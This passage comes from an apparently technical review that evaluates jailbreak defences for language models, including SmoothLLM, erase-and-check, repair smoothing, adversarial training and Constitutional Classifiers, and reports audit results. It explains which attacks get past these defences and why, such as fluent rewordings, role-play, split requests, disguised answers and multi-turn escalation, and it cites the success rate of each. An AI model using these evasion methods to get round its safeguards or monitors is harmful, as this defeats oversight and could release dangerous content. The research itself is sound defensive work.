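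The proof does not cover reworded requests. The right-hand side of the inequality is the filter's accuracy on the wording the attacker started from, and the 92% and 100% figures come from AdvBench's blunt instructions. If the attacker starts from the "Gran" version, deleting parts of it cannot recover the password request. The filter may still recognise the new wording, but the certificate is not evidence that it will.

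### SmoothLLM and its assumption about the attack

SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, it returns one of those, and otherwise one of the others. Robey and colleagues had noticed that changing 10% of a tuned suffix's characters reduced its success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change.

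Their certificate turns this observation into an assumption. A suffix $S$ attached to a request $G$ is $k$-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed:

$$J(M(G+S')) = 0 \iff d_H(S,S') \ge k$$

Here $d_H$ counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. If $\alpha$ is the probability that one random copy doesn't jailbreak the model, the defence succeeds with probability

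$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

In the Llama 2 experiments, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt changes about nine characters of the suffix. If five changes are enough to break the suffix, nearly every copy is safe. Even if each copy is safe with probability only $\alpha = 0.8$, a vote among ten copies succeeds 99.4% of the time.

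The smoothing proofs for classifiers assume only a limit on the attacker's edits, and the defender measures the votes. SmoothLLM's proof also assumes that the attack is fragile, but the attacker can choose one that isn't. A few typos don't change what a role-play story asks for, so the chance $\alpha$ that a single altered copy gets a safe response can be low, and voting then lowers the chance of a safe response further. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a single copy would be safe 20% of the time, but a vote among ten would be safe only 3% of the time.

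The experiments show the same divide. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, it cut the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also made answers to harmless questions less accurate. With 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

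### The 2025 and 2026 revisions

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the $k$-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it fails even for tuned suffixes. As they changed more characters, the attack success rate decayed roughly exponentially but never reached zero. For random character swaps on Llama 2, they fitted

$$\text{success rate}(k) \approx 0.292\, e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

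They therefore assume only that a jailbreak succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. On the fitted curve, $\varepsilon = 5\%$ requires $k = 6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, changing 10% of the characters changes at least six in the suffix about 98% of the time, so the probability $\alpha$ that the jailbreak fails on one copy is at least $0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.93$. They recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee, though by their formula two would be enough.

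The new assumption is more realistic, but it is still an assumption about the attack. Because of the curve's last term, no value of $k$ gives an $\varepsilon$ below 1.3%. More seriously, the curve averages over many suffixes, while the formula needs the limit to hold for each one. If 95% of suffixes always break and 5% never do, the average success rate is again 5%, but the suffixes that never break get through however many copies are in the vote. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that attackers don't adapt to the defence, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

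Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. After scrambling each copy, they rewrite it into normal text, for example by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or summarising it, and then let the copies vote. They prove that the vote refuses with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability

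$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}$$

For ten copies and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, this requires $\alpha \ge 0.89$. They call the bound tight, but the exact formula above requires only about 0.70. For two copies, which they also test to reduce computation, the bound requires a probability above 1 and so guarantees nothing. More importantly, the theorem takes $\alpha$ as given. To connect it to the amount of scrambling, they assume that refusals rise at least in proportion to the scrambling, which may not hold for a fluent attack.

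Their measurements are more useful than the theorem. These are attack success rates on Vicuna, with its accuracy on a test of following instructions:

| Defence | GCG suffixes | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% | 37.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
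| Scramble and repair | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR both write fluent prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo also combines different jailbreak strategies. Every defence, including the uncertified perplexity filter, stops most adversarial suffixes. Erase-and-check and the repair method are also fairly effective against fluent prompts, but erase-and-check halves the model's accuracy on instructions. PAIR rarely succeeds against erase-and-check because that method's filter detects the rewritten requests, which the certificate doesn't guarantee. When Lin and colleagues let PAIR adapt to the repair method, PAIR's success rate rose only from 20% to 22%, but they could not adapt gradient-based attacks to the repair method.

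### The 2026 audit

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (August 2026) tested six defences that work on the prompt or the conversation against fluent jailbreaks. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes and what should happen if fluent attacks violate that assumption. A safety classifier judged the answers, and people checked a subset of its labels.

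The table shows attack success rates for single prompts. The mean covers all six models, and the other columns show the three whose results moved most:

| Defence | Mean | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Masking and refilling words | 10.7% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
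| Voting over paraphrases | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% | 1.2% |

No defence lowered the mean attack success rate by more than 2.7 points. Attacks succeeded 13.16% of the time against erase-and-check whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end, as expected if the harmful request has no suffix that can be deleted. The perplexity filter flagged no prompts in 3,000 trials because the attacks read like normal text.

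Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe, since 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence had a higher attack success rate than the undefended model. The evidence for this is weaker. Erase-and-check and perplexity filters can only block prompts, so neither can make an attack succeed, yet the success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 under erase-and-check and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 under the filter. Those rises must have another cause, most likely random variation in the models' answers or the judge's labels. The 14-point rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM is only slightly larger than the one on DeepSeek-R1. It is statistically significant on its own ($p \approx 0.03$), but Pratap and colleagues didn't correct for the 30 comparisons. SmoothLLM's voting could plausibly cause such a rise when most copies of a prompt succeed, so the harm may be real.

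The mean also includes four models, out of six, that refused every prompt without any defence and so had no room to improve. Attacks spread over four turns were far more successful, working in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations. They worked 75.7% of the time on DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every prompt in the earlier test. A monitor that read each conversation as it developed flagged 12.1% of the 2,526 successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so it did no better than flagging conversations at random. However, Pratap and colleagues had to choose the monitor's stopping rule themselves, and the monitor's designers had reported that it stopped 93% of attacks on their own benchmark.

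The attackers in this audit didn't know which defence they faced and didn't adapt to it. An attacker who adapted would probably succeed more often, so the results are an optimistic estimate of how well these defences handle fluent attacks.

### Defences that don't start from an original text

Other approaches replace the limit on the prompt with something else, but none of them proves anything about the prompts an attacker can type:

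| Approach | Where the limit lies | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Training on balls in embedding space | Distance from a harmful request's vectors | The model resists more of the attacks that testers tried |
| Sampling from an attack generator | Whatever the generator writes | That generator rarely succeeds, even after training against the defence |
| Judging the output | Harmful detail in the response | Testers failed to get it in the time they spent |

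**Balls in embedding space.** Generating a new jailbreak at every training step is too slow for large models. Two methods from 2024, CAT and CAPO, instead shift the embedding vectors of a harmful request in the direction that most weakens the refusal, and train the model to refuse anyway. Nearly all of the shifted vectors correspond to no text, as is true of points in the balls around word vectors used to train classifiers.

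The training nevertheless helps against real jailbreaks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It proves an upper bound on the error under token-level attacks for simplified networks called linear transformers, and this bound gets lower as the ball used in training gets larger. The result supports the method but doesn't provide a certified radius for a real chat model.

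*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two related results. MixAT adds some real token attacks to the embedding-space training and takes about as long to run. Fu and colleagues found in 2025, in theory and in experiments, that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes of quadratically greater length. If that relation holds, doubling the length used in training would quadruple the length the model can withstand. This would help against suffix attacks, which a bounded set already describes well, but it doesn't cover reworded requests and stories, which have no suffix to measure.

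**Attack generators.** A tester can also train a language model to write attacks and define the set as whatever it produces, much as a paraphrase generator defines a paraphrase set. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate small attacker against each combination of model and defence. The attackers write suffixes and whole jailbreak prompts, so the test isn't limited to one form of attack.

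This is a harder test than the audit's fixed prompts, because the attacker learns from the defence's weaknesses. The paper reports that its defence reduces attack success on open-weight reasoning models. As with any search, a generator's failure to find an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and by the paper's own account, other published attacks are stronger than its own. The attackers also didn't seem to transfer easily to frontier models, so a defender can't reuse one generator's results for another model.

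The third approach judges the response, which is where the harm occurs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers that screen prompts and responses for a specific kind of dangerous content. The paper's graders compare each response with a list of topics that a full answer would cover, and they count the attack as successful if the response covers enough of those topics in the right context.

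*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor that Anthropic built for its own models. Paid testers looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

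The older system had one classifier for prompts and another that read responses alone. Testers got past it by splitting a harmful request into pieces that the model put back together, or by having the model disguise its answer. The new classifier reads the response together with the prompt, which makes a disguise harder to maintain. Testers used three versions of the system:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
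|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |

The improvement from the first row to the second is plausible but uncertain. If the two systems were equally weak, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would still be found in the second about a quarter of the time. The time needed to break them also suggests an improvement. Four strategies got answers to all eight questions from the older system, after an average of 27 hours each, while only one did so against the new classifier, after 100 hours.

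The final version adds a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In more than 1,700 hours, no tester found a strategy that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. If testers find such strategies at a steady rate, that rate could still be as high as about one every 570 hours, at 95% confidence. Skilled attackers may be faster. Experts outside the paid programme found strategies that worked on every question against the version in the third row, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

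These figures measure how much effort an attack takes, which suits jailbreaks because they have no original text. They cover only one subject area and only strategies that work on most of its questions, so an attack that gets a single dangerous answer wouldn't count as high-risk. Getting past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that disguised requests and answers, but only to 49% under another. Attackers can therefore probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

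The final system flagged only 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system in 2025. Few ordinary requests are likely to be one word away from a question about weapons, but more of a chemistry teacher's or biosecurity researcher's requests may be, so these users could see far more refusals than the average suggests.
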